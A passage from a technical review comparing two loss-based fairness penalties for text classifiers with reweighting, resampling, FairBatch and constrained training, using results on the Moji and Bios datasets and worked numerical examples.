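Jones and colleagues treat equal rates and the best performance for each group as separate goals, and say that choosing between them requires ethical knowledge of the application. They consider levelling down "likely unacceptable" in fields such as medical diagnosis. A developer who uses either of Shen and colleagues' penalties has partly made that choice, because an absolute difference shrinks by the same amount whether the model improves for the worse-off group or gets equally worse for the better-off one.

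### Penalties that only raise the worst-off group

The max version avoids that choice because it never gives a cell less than its ordinary weight. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare the same two ideas in lending, using one objective that penalises the difference between two groups' costs and another that penalises only the higher cost. They prove that giving more weight to fairness can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate under the first objective, but never lowers either group's rate under the second.

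They illustrated this with US credit scores, using each group's rejection rate as its cost. Penalising the higher cost and penalising the gap between costs both lowered the score Black applicants needed. The score white applicants needed stayed near 600 when only the higher cost counted, but rose to about 700 under the gap penalty. In a simulation where loans also changed people's later scores, a small weight on the higher cost reduced the lender's future losses. With the gap penalty, the lender did best when the penalty's weight was zero, because it lost more by turning away white applicants than it gained from accepting more Black applicants.

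The guarantee relies on a separate threshold for each group, which lets the lender accept more people from one group without changing decisions for the other. In Shen and colleagues' classifier, both groups share the same parameters, and more correct decisions in one class can mean more mistakes in another, so the max version can still hurt the better-off group. On Moji, its estimated TPR for the better-off cells was 82.8 percent, compared with 92.2 percent under ordinary training.

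Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with several attributes at once in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. In each batch, their method finds the age, race or sex group with the lowest average predicted probability of disease among people who have it. The penalty pushes that group's scores above those of people without the disease. A second term takes the healthy group with the highest average probability and pushes its scores below those of people with the disease.

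On 3,300 eye scans, Kurian and colleagues' measure of unequal error rates fell from 0.354 to 0.226. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, fell by only 0.006. They say that the method avoids helping one group at another's expense. However, their fairness measures use the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest, and a ratio of 0.9 could mean true positive rates of 81 and 90 percent or 63 and 70 percent. The small change in AUC doesn't confirm the claim either, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold at which the model makes decisions. Checking the claim would require each group's true positive and false positive rates before and after training.

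Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require acceptable performance for every group rather than equal performance. With a minimum TPR of 75 percent, the surgeon classifier would have to improve for women, and making it worse for men would not help meet the target. A loss penalty could work similarly by adding λ times the amount by which a cell's loss exceeds a chosen limit. A cell above the limit would have a weight of p(y,a) + λ, and any other cell would keep its ordinary weight, so no weight could be negative.

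The developer would still have to choose a limit that a model can reach. In the earlier example of two classes with identical texts, the two recalls can't add up to more than 100 percent, so no extra weight could bring both to 75 percent.

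## Which of the two penalties does better in experiments?

Neither penalty is better on all data. On Moji, where the two classes are equally common, they give almost the same results. On Bios, both narrow the gap between women and men by the same amount, but the global penalty lowers the average score across occupations much less. When the classes in Moji's training data were made unequal, the global penalty also lost less accuracy, although the balanced test set accounts for at least part of that advantage. All of these comparisons date from 2022 and come from the same five researchers.

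### The original comparison

Shen and colleagues used language models that other teams had already trained. For Moji they used DeepMoji, which was trained on 1.2 billion English tweets, and for Bios they used BERT-base, a general model of English text. Each model turns a text into a list of numbers. They kept both models fixed and trained only a small two-layer classifier that takes these numbers as input. Training ran for at most 60 passes through the data and stopped early if results on the development set had not improved for five passes.

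Freezing the language model makes the comparison cleaner, because ordinary training and both penalties work from the same description of each text. The researchers chose λ to reduce bias while keeping accuracy close to the method's best on the development set, and they used judgement to balance the two. The scores are averages over ten runs, and the figures after ± show how much the runs varied.

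| Dataset | Training | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | Ordinary | – | 72.09 ± 0.65 | 40.21 ± 1.23 |
| Moji | Within-class | – | 75.03 ± 0.25 | 10.83 ± 1.40 |
| Moji | Global | – | 75.20 ± 0.20 | 11.49 ± 1.07 |
| Bios | Ordinary | 75.95 ± 0.10 | 82.19 ± 0.04 | 16.68 ± 0.46 |
| Bios | Within-class | 72.07 ± 0.18 | 81.52 ± 0.06 | 12.80 ± 0.42 |
| Bios | Global | 75.11 ± 0.18 | 81.74 ± 0.07 | 12.72 ± 0.51 |

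On Moji, both penalties cut GAP by more than 70 percent and raised micro F1 by about three points. The within-class penalty had the smaller GAP, but only by 0.66 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that is about 1.2 standard errors, too little to rank the two. The paper's significance tests don't show which is better either, because they compare only the better of the two penalties with the best rival method.

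Two later experiments gave similar results on Moji. Shen and colleagues reran the within-class penalty when they released *fairlib* and got an accuracy of 75.28 percent and a GAP of 10.77, averaged over five runs. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues reran both penalties, trying 40 values of λ for each and choosing the one with the lowest DTO on the development set. The within-class penalty reached 75.09 percent accuracy with a GAP of 9.30, and the global penalty 75.60 percent with a GAP of 10.17. Their DTO scores were 26.59 and 26.43, compared with 47.90 for ordinary training. In both direct comparisons of the two penalties, the within-class penalty was slightly fairer and the global penalty slightly more accurate. They may just represent different points on much the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

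On Bios, the reduction in GAP was far smaller, at about 23 percent for either penalty in the original comparison. The penalties differed clearly in macro F1, where the within-class penalty lost 3.9 points against ordinary training and the global penalty lost 0.8. In the rerun with *fairlib*, the within-class penalty reduced GAP by a similar proportion, from 14.89 to 11.13, but the rerun did not include the global penalty.

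### Why unequal classes separate the penalties

The two penalties are identical when every class has the same average loss. Moji comes close to this because its two classes mirror each other, each with one large cell where the model's loss is low and one small cell where it is high.

In Bios, the overall loss mostly reflects a few large occupations, and a rare occupation's loss can be far above it. Suppose the model does badly on both male and female rappers, but worse on the female ones. The table adds the within-class penalty to the earlier calculation for rappers, using the values of λ from the experiment.

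| Training | Weight of female rappers | Weight of male rappers | Weight of all rappers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03% | 0.32% | 0.35% |
| Within-class, λ = 0.01 | 1.03% | −0.68% | 0.35% |
| Global, λ = 0.005 | 0.53% | 0.82% | 1.35% |

The global penalty gives rappers nearly four times their usual influence on training. The within-class penalty leaves their total influence unchanged and makes the model worse at recognising male rappers, who are 90 percent of the class.

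The same could happen in many occupations. In 12 of the 28, the female and male cells each hold less than 1 percent of the training data, according to Han and colleagues' counts. With λ = 0.01, whichever gender has the lower loss in such an occupation gets a negative weight. These 12 occupations account for 43 percent of macro F1 but only 8.5 percent of the biographies. If their F1 scores fell by an average of nine points, that alone would explain the within-class penalty's drop in macro F1, and micro F1 would fall by less than about one point, as it did. Shen and colleagues don't report scores for each occupation, so this explanation is untested.

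The two penalties also used different values of λ, and a smaller λ generally does less damage. At λ = 0.005, only 22 cells would be small enough to get a negative weight under the within-class penalty, compared with 32 at λ = 0.01. The choice of λ could therefore explain part of the difference in macro F1, but probably not all of it, because Shen and colleagues also plotted macro F1 against GAP for a range of λ values and again saw an advantage for the global penalty.

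Shen and colleagues conclude that the global penalty deals better with class imbalance. It does deal with it better than the within-class penalty, but ordinary training still had the highest macro F1. The extra false predictions of rare occupations apparently lowered macro F1 slightly more than the extra recall raised it.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that rare classes cause the separation. When the researchers kept only the eight most common occupations, the results followed a trend like the one on Moji. The largest of these is about seven times the size of the smallest, compared with 84 times in the full dataset. However, the researchers designed that experiment to study the amount of training data, not to compare the two penalties.

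### Four ways of changing Moji's training data

Moji and Bios differ in language, number of classes and much else, so comparing them can't show that class imbalance is the cause. To isolate its effect, Han and colleagues resampled Moji's training tweets. They varied the share of happy tweets and, separately, the link between class and group, measured as the share of AAE tweets that are happy, which equals the share of SAE tweets that are sad. At 50 percent, class and group are unrelated. The researchers did not change the test set, which has a quarter of its tweets in each combination of class and group.

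| Happy tweets in training | Link between class and group | Within-class penalty | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Varied from 20% to 80% | Accuracy and GAP steady | Accuracy and GAP steady |
| Varied from 20% to 80% | 50% | Accuracy depends on class balance | Accuracy steady |
| 90% | Varied from 10% to 90% | GAP depends on the link | GAP steady, accuracy and DTO among the best |
| Varied from 10% to 90% | 90% | Accuracy depends on class balance, GAP fairly steady | Accuracy and DTO among the best, GAP fairly steady |

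The paper presents these results as graphs and describes them in words, so they show which method held up but not by how much.

When the classes were equally common, changing the link affected ordinary training a lot but hardly affected either penalty. Oddly, ordinary training was less fair when the link was 50 percent, with all four cells the same size, than when it was 40 percent. Equal numbers of examples therefore did not guarantee equal treatment, perhaps because the frozen language model represents the two varieties of English differently.

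When only the class balance changed, GAP stayed between about 10 and 18 points for every method, including ordinary training, so the within-class penalty had little unfairness between groups to correct. Suppose 80 percent of the training tweets are happy, with each happy cell holding 40 percent of the data and each sad cell 10 percent. The within-class penalty can move weight between AAE and SAE, but happy tweets keep 80 percent of the total weight for any λ. If the sad tweets have the higher losses, the global penalty with λ = 0.15 gives every cell a weight of 25 percent.

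The last row of the table combines both problems. If 90 percent of tweets are happy and the link is also 90 percent, the four cells hold 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent of the data. The within-class penalty only moves weight within each class, so it can still weaken the shortcut from AAE to "happy" but can't reduce the overall preference for "happy". That would explain why its GAP held fairly steady while its accuracy changed with the class balance.

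The third row is less certain. Han and colleagues say that the link affected the fairness of most methods, with the global penalty among the exceptions. But when they summarise the Moji results, they say that nearly all methods, including the within-class penalty, were consistent in fairness, accuracy and DTO. They give no table of scores to show which description is more accurate.

### Does the balanced test set favour the global penalty?

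Half of the tweets in Moji's test set are happy, even when 80 or 90 percent of the training tweets are. A model trained on those tweets learns that most tweets are happy, so it predicts "happy" too often on the test set. The global penalty counteracts this tendency. Its higher accuracy could therefore come from correcting the mismatch between training and test data, without the model getting any better at telling happy tweets from sad ones.

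To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model gives every tweet a happiness score. In each class, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 1.2 higher for happy tweets than for sad ones. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the model gets 72.6 percent of each class right, which is close to the accuracies measured on Moji.

If 80 percent of the training tweets are happy, the model makes the fewest mistakes on them by lowering the cut-off by ln(0.8/0.2) / 1.2, or about 1.16. The table shows the model's results on a balanced test set and on one with the same mix as the training data.

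| Cut-off | Recall, happy | Recall, sad | Accuracy, 50% happy | Accuracy, 80% happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training mix | 96.0% | 28.9% | 62.5% | 82.6% |
| Halfway between the classes | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

Both rows use the same scores and differ only in the cut-off. The halfway cut-off is ten points ahead on the balanced test set and ten points behind on a test set that matches the training data. If GAP were 15 for both models, the DTO ranking would also reverse, with the halfway cut-off better on the balanced test set (31 against 40) and worse on the matching one (31 against 23).

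How Han and colleagues chose λ may have added to this effect. Moji's development set is normally balanced like its test set. If they kept it that way, choosing the λ with the lowest DTO on that set would favour a value at which the global penalty shifts the model towards an even class mix, which the within-class penalty doesn't do at any λ. A developer whose development data had the same imbalance as the training data would probably choose a smaller λ for the global penalty, or see less benefit from it.

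Whether the balanced test is appropriate depends on how the model will be used. Moving the cut-off is an improvement if happy and sad tweets will be equally common in practice, or if missing a sad tweet is much worse than missing a happy one. But if the training data is representative of the tweets the model will classify, moving the cut-off causes more mistakes overall. In that case, the experiments on Moji don't support choosing the global penalty.

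#### Evidence from matched and mismatched test sets

No experiment has tested the two penalties on both kinds of test set, but experiments with other methods show that the choice of test set can reverse a conclusion about accuracy. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested Moji classifiers on a balanced set and on one with the same 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent mix as the training data. It compared ordinary training with four methods that reduce bias by changing the data or the training.

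| Moji test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, four bias-reduction methods |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 71.9% | 74.0% to 74.8% |
| Same mix as the training data | 79.1% | 72.0% to 73.6% |

Every method seemed to improve both accuracy and fairness on the balanced set, but on the matched set each lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 7.1 points. They still narrowed the TPR gap and improved DTO there. Kuzmin and colleagues saw the same tendency on a version of Bios with only nurses and surgeons. The four methods lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 1.9 points on the matched test set and changed it by no more than half a point in either direction on the balanced one.

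Both Moji test sets in that study have as many happy as sad tweets and differ only in the link between class and group. The results are therefore most relevant to the original Moji comparison, in which both penalties beat ordinary training by about three points. The drop of about six points estimated earlier for the within-class penalty on the training mix is in line with the losses that Kuzmin and colleagues measured for other methods, and the same calculation gives a nearly identical drop for the global penalty. The test set overstates the performance of both penalties equally on the original Moji data, but favours the global penalty when the class balance changes too.

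#### What the objection leaves standing

For a finished model, changing the test mix doesn't systematically change GAP, because each TPR is calculated within one class and one group. So if the global penalty did keep GAP steadier when 90 percent of the training tweets were happy, the different mix in the balanced test set can't explain that advantage. The cut-off can still affect GAP. When a model recognises 96 percent of happy tweets, there is little room for a large gap between groups in that class. Moving the cut-off towards the middle can widen that gap while narrowing the one in the other class.

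The original Bios results also hold up in part. The Bios test set has the same natural mix of occupations as the training data, so a penalty gains nothing by correcting for a mismatch. Even so, the global penalty beat the within-class one by 0.22 points of micro F1, about seven standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations. It led by 3.0 points in macro F1, but that measure gives every occupation equal weight, much as a balanced test set would. The size of the global penalty's lead on Bios therefore depends on how much weight the user gives to rare occupations.

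### Changing the balance of Bios

Han and colleagues also varied the training data for Bios. They mixed its natural distribution P with a target distribution Q, using

P′ = (1 − α)P + αQ.

With α = 0 the data keeps its natural mix, and with α = 1 it matches the target. Values between 1 and 2 go past the target, so common groups become rare and vice versa. The experiments used two targets. In the first, all 56 cells are the same size. In the second, each occupation keeps its natural share of the data but has equal numbers of women and men. Under the second target, for example, nurses are 90 percent women at α = 0, 50 percent at α = 1 and 10 percent at α = 2.

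The global penalty did best with the first target, when both occupations and genders were imbalanced. With the second target, it did worse than the within-class penalty. Han and colleagues note this when discussing fairness. Their explanation, mentioned earlier, is consistent with the global penalty missing gaps within occupations that have a high loss.

Both series begin with the same natural data at α = 0, so the two findings can't both hold there for the same measure. They must concern different measures or different parts of the range. The global penalty may be ahead on accuracy or DTO and behind on GAP, or its advantage may appear mainly above α = 1, where the data is heavily imbalanced in the opposite direction.

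That upper range is poorly suited to comparing classifiers. The formula can give a large cell a negative share, which the researchers replace with zero before rescaling the rest. With equal cells as the target, this removes all professors, who make up 30 percent of the test set, from the training data once α exceeds about 1.15. At α = 2 it also removes physicians, and the two occupations together make up 40 percent of the test biographies. A model can't learn to recognise an occupation without examples, so its accuracy can hardly exceed 60 percent. Each missing occupation also counts as perfectly fair under GAP, because recall is zero for both women and men. Results below α = 1 are more relevant to realistic data.

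The Bios test set keeps its natural imbalance throughout, which avoids the mismatch in Moji at α = 0 but makes GAP noisier. If the test set has the same proportions as the training data, it contains about 34 female rappers, and one more correct answer raises their TPR by three points. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of problem for two classes by listing every possible combination of right and wrong decisions for a dataset of a given size and treating them all as equally likely. They found that differences in TPR are more sensitive to class imbalance than differences in accuracy. Real classifiers don't produce all combinations equally often, but the result is a reason not to compare the GAP of 11 on Moji directly with the GAP of 13 on Bios.

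### Predicting a number instead of a class

In a last experiment, Han and colleagues applied both penalties to regression, where a model predicts a number. The data were 2,883 Facebook posts, which two annotators had rated from 1 to 9 for how positive they were. The protected attribute was the gender of the post's author. Since the penalties need classes, the researchers divided the posts into four equal-sized groups by rating, and they replaced cross-entropy with squared error. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and unfairness by the difference in that correlation between women and men.

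| Training | Correlation × 100 | Gap between women and men | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.38 ± 2.48 | 14.82 ± 0.40 | 39.50 |
| Within-class | 65.88 ± 0.89 | 14.95 ± 0.40 | 37.25 |
| Global | 65.37 ± 1.29 | 14.97 ± 0.39 | 37.73 |

Neither penalty reduced the gap. Their better DTO scores came entirely from higher correlations, and the two penalties differed by less than the variation between runs. Each group of ratings contained a quarter of the posts, so there was no rare class for the global penalty to help. A second test, on ratings of the posts' emotional intensity, also showed no clear difference between the penalties and no clear gain in fairness.

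These results are weak evidence about equal opportunity. The penalties were designed to equalise squared errors within each range of ratings, but the fairness measure compared correlations across all ratings. Two groups can have equal errors and unequal correlations if one group's ratings are more spread out. The dataset is also small. A batch of 64 posts has only about eight for each combination of rating group and gender, so the direction of the penalty would often depend on chance.

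### Later tests

We found no later study that directly compares the two penalties, whether on fine-tuned models (where training also changes the underlying language model), large language models, other text datasets or more than two groups. The evidence for preferring one penalty over the other therefore still dates from 2022.

Related work has not filled this gap. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, used the global penalty as a comparison method on tweets and biographies but left out the within-class one. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues divided the people in Bios into four groups by gender and economic status. This would have been a natural test of the penalties with more than two groups, but their main comparison included neither. The datasets have hardly changed either. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*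 (2025) still uses Moji and Bios, and Kuzmin and colleagues explain that few datasets record protected attributes.

Fine-tuning could change how the two penalties compare, as well as their scores. Like the image models discussed earlier, a large fine-tuned language model might fit almost all of its training data. Every class would then have a training loss close to zero, so the differences in loss between classes, which make the two penalties behave differently, would nearly disappear during training, even if rare classes still did worse on new data. With more than two groups, group sizes also affect the within-class penalty, so its near-tie with the global penalty on Moji may not hold on data with three or four groups of very different sizes.

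## How does the penalty compare with reweighting, resampling and hard constraints?

In published experiments, neither penalty has a lasting advantage over reweighting, resampling or hard constraints. In the 2022 comparison, the penalties had the smallest GAP on Moji, but fixed reweighting and an adaptive sampling method called FairBatch had smaller GAPs on Bios. When the same researchers later tuned the methods more carefully, several other methods matched or beat the within-class penalty on Moji. Reweighting, resampling and hard constraints all change how much each cell counts in training, so their weights can be compared directly.

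### Fixed weights from cell counts

The simplest alternative is to weight the examples before training, using only the number of examples in each cell (a combination of class and group). Han and colleagues compare several ways of doing this in *Balancing out Bias*. Balancing within classes gives the groups in a class equal total weight and leaves the class's total unchanged. Balancing all cells gives each cell the same share of the total weight, which is 1/56 on Bios.

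| Cell | Biographies | Ordinary weight | Balanced within classes | All cells balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female rappers | 88 | 0.03% | 0.18% | 1.79% |
| Male rappers | 823 | 0.32% | 0.18% | 1.79% |
| Female nurses | 11,189 | 4.35% | 2.39% | 1.79% |
| Male nurses | 1,127 | 0.44% | 2.39% | 1.79% |

Balancing within classes is like the within-class penalty, because both move weight only between groups in the same class. Balancing all cells is like the global penalty, because both can also move weight from common classes to rare ones. Fixed weights are always positive, so raising a cell's loss never by itself lowers the training objective. But unlike the penalties' weights, they don't adjust to how well the model is doing on each cell.

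### Why resampling can beat reweighting

A developer can also change a cell's influence by drawing its examples more or less often. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) notes that sampling with unequal probabilities gives the same gradient on average as weighting the examples. Individual batches can still look very different.

An ordinary batch of 2,048 biographies contains 0.7 female rappers on average, and about half of all batches contain none. Reweighting all cells equally makes each female rapper count about 52 times as much as in ordinary training, so this cell has a large influence on some steps and none on others. With resampling, a batch contains about 37 female rappers, drawn repeatedly from the same 88, so their influence is much steadier.

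Downsampling also avoids extreme weights but discards examples from the larger cells. Han and colleagues tested both approaches on Bios.

| Training | Biographies used | Accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Balanced within classes, reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Balanced within classes, downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| All cells balanced, reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
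| All cells balanced, downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |

When balancing within classes, downsampling was fairer and more accurate than reweighting, despite using only a seventh of the data. When balancing all cells, it was less fair and less accurate than reweighting. Every cell had to be cut to the size of the smallest, the 88 female rappers, which left fewer than 5,000 biographies across the 56 cells.

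### FairBatch: sampling that follows the losses

FairBatch starts from ordinary sampling and adjusts the probabilities during training. For a class y with two groups, it draws examples of that class from group 0 with probability r and from group 1 with probability p(y) − r, where p(y) is the class's share of the data. After each pass through the data, it compares the two groups' losses within the class and moves r by a fixed step α towards the group with the higher loss. With several classes, it changes r only for the class with the largest loss gap.

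These probabilities act as cell weights and, like the within-class penalty, leave each class's total weight unchanged. Unlike the penalty's changes, FairBatch's accumulate. In the earlier four-cell example, weights of 0.03 for group 0 and 0.07 for group 1 would keep the two class B losses equal, but the penalty reaches those weights only on average. Starting from 0.05 for each group, FairBatch with α = 0.005 would reach them after four adjustments and then stay within one step of them.

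Roh and colleagues prove that r gets this close to its best value when there is only one gap to control and the losses meet certain conditions, such as being convex. The proof also assumes that the model is fully trained at each value of r, and it does not cover neural networks or several classes.

The FairBatch experiments with logistic regression show the benefit of adapting. Unfairness here is the largest gap between a group's TPR and the overall TPR. On COMPAS, it was 23.9 points after ordinary training, 13.7 with a fixed reweighting and 2.2 with FairBatch. On Adult, the fixed reweighting increased it from 5.4 to 13.4 points, while FairBatch reduced it to 1.1. FairBatch left accuracy almost unchanged on both datasets.

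They also fine-tuned two image networks to classify faces into four age bands, with race as the protected attribute. FairBatch reduced the largest difference in prediction rates from 31.1 to 22.0 points in one network and from 29.4 to 20.2 in the other. The remaining gaps are much larger than those left by logistic regression, but the reductions show that the method can help when training changes the whole network.

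Shen and colleagues argue that their penalties are more flexible than FairBatch because its sampling probabilities must stay between zero and one, while their weights have no limits. For the within-class penalty with two groups, however, the only added flexibility is that one group's weight in a class can be negative, which rewards a higher loss for the better-off group. The two weights in a class always add up to the class's share, so one can exceed that share only if the other is negative.

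### Hard constraints

Constrained training sets a limit on the gap instead of a penalty weight. It minimises L subject to

|L(y,0) − L(y,1)| ≤ ε for every class y.

A common way to enforce the limits is to give each class a multiplier, μ(y), which rises while the gap is above ε and falls towards zero while it is below. At each training step, the worse-off cell's loss has weight p(y,a) + μ(y) and the better-off cell's loss has weight p(y,a) − μ(y). These are the weights of the within-class penalty with μ(y) in place of λ.

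Suppose, as before, that reducing the gap in class B from 0.4 to d raises the ordinary loss by 0.025 (d − 0.4)². Limiting the gap to 0.2 then requires a multiplier of 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.01. The penalty with λ = 0.01 also leaves a gap of 0.2, so the two methods produce the same model. With many classes, such as the 28 occupations, a penalty with a single λ shifts the weights by the same amount in every class, while constraints allow a larger shift where the gap is hard to close and none where it is already small enough. Constraints can still produce negative weights, because a multiplier can grow larger than a cell's share of the data.

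Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, repeat two arguments for constraints. The right penalty weight can vary between datasets, and a limit makes it clearer what the finished model has to satisfy. The second argument is weaker when the limit applies to losses. A developer who limits the loss gap to 0.1 still doesn't know how large the TPR gap can be, since even groups with equal losses can have very different TPRs.

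#### Using real decisions to set the multipliers

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, address this problem by treating training as a game between two players. The first player chooses the model's parameters using the training data and can use a smooth surrogate for the constraint. The second chooses the multipliers using separate validation data and counts the model's right and wrong decisions. If the losses were equal but the TPRs on the validation data still differed by 20 points, the second player would keep increasing the multiplier.

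Separate data also helps because a model that barely meets a limit on its training data will usually exceed it slightly on new data. In Cotter and colleagues' method, the size of this excess depends on the size of the validation set and the number of constraints, not on the complexity of the model. Choosing λ by the GAP on a development set is a simpler version of the same idea, with one number for all classes and no adjustment during training.

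The method has two drawbacks. The versions with guarantees produce a random mixture of models, so two people with identical features could get different decisions. The validation set also needs enough examples of every cell, which is hard for cells as small as the female rappers in Bios.

Constraints can also be hard to satisfy. Drawing on many experiments with real classification tasks, *Proxy Fairness* (2018) describes equal opportunity as a particularly challenging goal. In the worst cases across all the fairness goals tested, only degenerate models such as a random classifier met the target. The multipliers alone can't rule out a random classifier, because its TPRs are equal across groups.

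### Was this the first objective of its kind?

Shen and colleagues say they are "the first to propose a weighted training objective that directly implements fairness metrics". That claim is too broad, because most components of their objective appear in earlier work.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, had already built equal opportunity into training by limiting the difference between two groups' losses on the positive class. If the loss counts mistakes and the limit is zero, their condition is exactly equal opportunity. For a loss that is linear in the model's score f, they rewrite it as

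Σₐ | E[f | Y = 1, A = a] − E[f | Y = 1] | = 0.

This has the same form as the within-class penalty for one class. It adds up the distances between each group's average score and the class average, whereas the within-class penalty uses cross-entropy instead of scores. Donini and colleagues also mention that applying the condition to both classes extends it to equalised odds.

They also bound the error from using a surrogate. Let f be positive when the model predicts the positive class, and let sign(f) be 1 or −1 accordingly. For true members of the positive class, the linear loss is (1 − f)/2. The TPR gap is then at most the gap in linear loss plus

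½ Σₐ | E[sign(f) − f | Y = 1, A = a] |.

Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 1, while half of the other group have a score of 3 and half have −1. Both groups average 1, so their linear losses are equal, but their TPRs are 100 and 50 percent. The extra term is 0.5, which is the whole gap. A developer can calculate this term for a trained model to see how far to trust the surrogate, whereas Shen and colleagues' derivation has no comparable check.

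Donini and colleagues set a hard limit and trained kernel methods, a family of models that includes support vector machines, on problems with two classes, whereas Shen and colleagues used a penalty with an adjustable weight to train neural networks on problems with any number of classes.

#### A penalty in a production system

Earlier work had also used an adjustable weight. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) at Google added a fairness penalty to a model that detected breaches of a product policy. A false positive meant taking action against someone who had done nothing wrong, so they wanted equal false positive rates across groups. They penalised the absolute correlation between the model's score and group membership among examples that followed the policy.

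With two groups, this correlation is a scaled difference in average scores,

√(q(1 − q)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ,

where m₀ and m₁ are the groups' average scores, q is one group's share of these examples and σ is the standard deviation of all their scores. Unlike the within-class penalty, it depends on group size even with two groups. For the same score difference and spread, the correlation is less than half as large when one group makes up 5 percent of the examples as when the groups are equal in size.

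For one sensitive group, the ratio of its false positive rate to everyone else's fell from 1.44 to 1.05. When Beutel and colleagues penalised the correlations for two sensitive groups at once, the second group's ratio fell to 1.11, but its own false positive rate did not fall, so its members were no less likely to face a mistaken action. Beutel and colleagues also acknowledge that reducing the correlation does not provably reduce the fairness measure.

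#### What was new in 2022

Earlier work also adjusted weights according to a fairness measure. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes an algorithm that gives more weight to a group's positive examples when the model recognises them less often than positive examples overall. Shen and colleagues call FairBatch the most relevant earlier work.

Earlier work had also applied equal opportunity to more than one class. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) defines it over any chosen set of favoured classes. Its definition is stricter than equal recall because it requires the full distribution of predictions for each of those classes to match between groups.

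Shen and colleagues seem to have been the first to penalise absolute differences in cross-entropy between groups in every class of a multi-class neural classifier, and to propose the global version. The weights p(y,a) ± λ follow from that penalty, but the idea of controlling equal opportunity through group losses is at least four years older.

### The rival results from 2022

Shen and colleagues compared the penalties with seven other ways of training. Reweighting balances every combination of class and group, while downsampling balances groups only within each class. Null-space projection repeatedly removes directions in the text representation that reveal the protected group. Adversarial training teaches the model to hide the group from other networks trained to predict it.

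| Training | Moji micro F1 | Moji GAP | Bios macro F1 | Bios micro F1 | Bios GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.09 | 40.21 | 75.95 | 82.19 | 16.68 |
| Null-space projection | 72.81 | 36.81 | 71.44 | 79.54 | 13.52 |
| Adversarial | 74.47 | 30.59 | 70.88 | 79.72 | 16.78 |
| Downsampling | 76.16 | 14.96 | 67.73 | 78.48 | 9.17 |
| Reweighting | 76.21 | 14.70 | 69.21 | 76.18 | 8.58 |
| Constrained | 75.22 | 15.92 | – | – | – |
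| FairBatch | 75.81 | 15.36 | 75.14 | 81.82 | 10.80 |
| Within-class penalty | 75.03 | 10.83 | 72.07 | 81.52 | 12.80 |
| Global penalty | 75.20 | 11.49 | 75.11 | 81.74 | 12.72 |

The classes in Moji are equally common, so reweighting and downsampling aim for the same balance, and their results are almost identical. Equal cell weights removed most of the gap but left nearly 15 points. The within-class penalty cut the gap by a further 3.9 points but lowered F1 by 1.2 points compared with reweighting. This is the clearest evidence that weights based on losses can reduce the gap further than weights based on counts can.

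On Bios, the ranking by GAP reverses and reweighting has the smallest gap, but its macro F1 is 6.7 points lower than ordinary training's and its micro F1 is 6.0 points lower. Its DTO, calculated with micro F1 and an ideal point of 100 on both measures, is 25.3, worse than ordinary training's 24.4. Shen and colleagues attribute the lost F1 to weights that reflect how common each cell is but not how difficult its class is. The size of the weights probably matters too, since professors make up about 30 percent of the biographies but have under 4 percent of the weight when all cells count equally.

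FairBatch is the stronger rival on Bios, where it beats the within-class penalty on all three measures. Its F1 scores are within 0.1 points of the global penalty's, and its GAP is 1.9 points smaller. Variation between runs would not easily explain a difference that large. Shen and colleagues suggest that FairBatch benefits from resampling instead of reweighting, and that the imbalance in Bios increases this benefit.

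With 1,000 or fewer training tweets from Moji, FairBatch did not learn a useful model, but training with either penalty did. The same happened with small samples of the eight most common occupations in Bios. When Shen and colleagues varied each method's main setting, the penalties gave a wider range of trade-offs between F1 and GAP than FairBatch did.

Constrained training had an average GAP of 15.92 on Moji, but its results varied far more between runs than those of the penalties, with a spread of 4.86 points compared with 1.40 for the within-class penalty. It did not converge on Bios, and Shen and colleagues presume it is brittle when there are many classes.

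### How better tuning changed the ranking

Shen and colleagues reran many of these methods for *fairlib*, which all five people who wrote the 2022 paper also worked on. They searched more systematically for good settings and used the same selection tools for every method. The results are averages over five runs, except for null-space projection, which was run once. Fairness is 100 minus GAP.

| Training | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness |
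|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.30 | 61.19 | 82.25 | 85.11 |
| Null-space projection | 73.34 | 85.60 | 82.30 | 88.62 |
| Adversarial, several discriminators | 75.55 | 90.40 | 81.85 | 90.64 |
| Balanced within classes | 75.39 | 87.75 | 83.83 | 90.54 |
| FairBatch | 75.06 | 90.55 | 82.24 | 89.50 |
| Within-class penalty | 75.28 | 89.23 | 81.78 | 88.87 |

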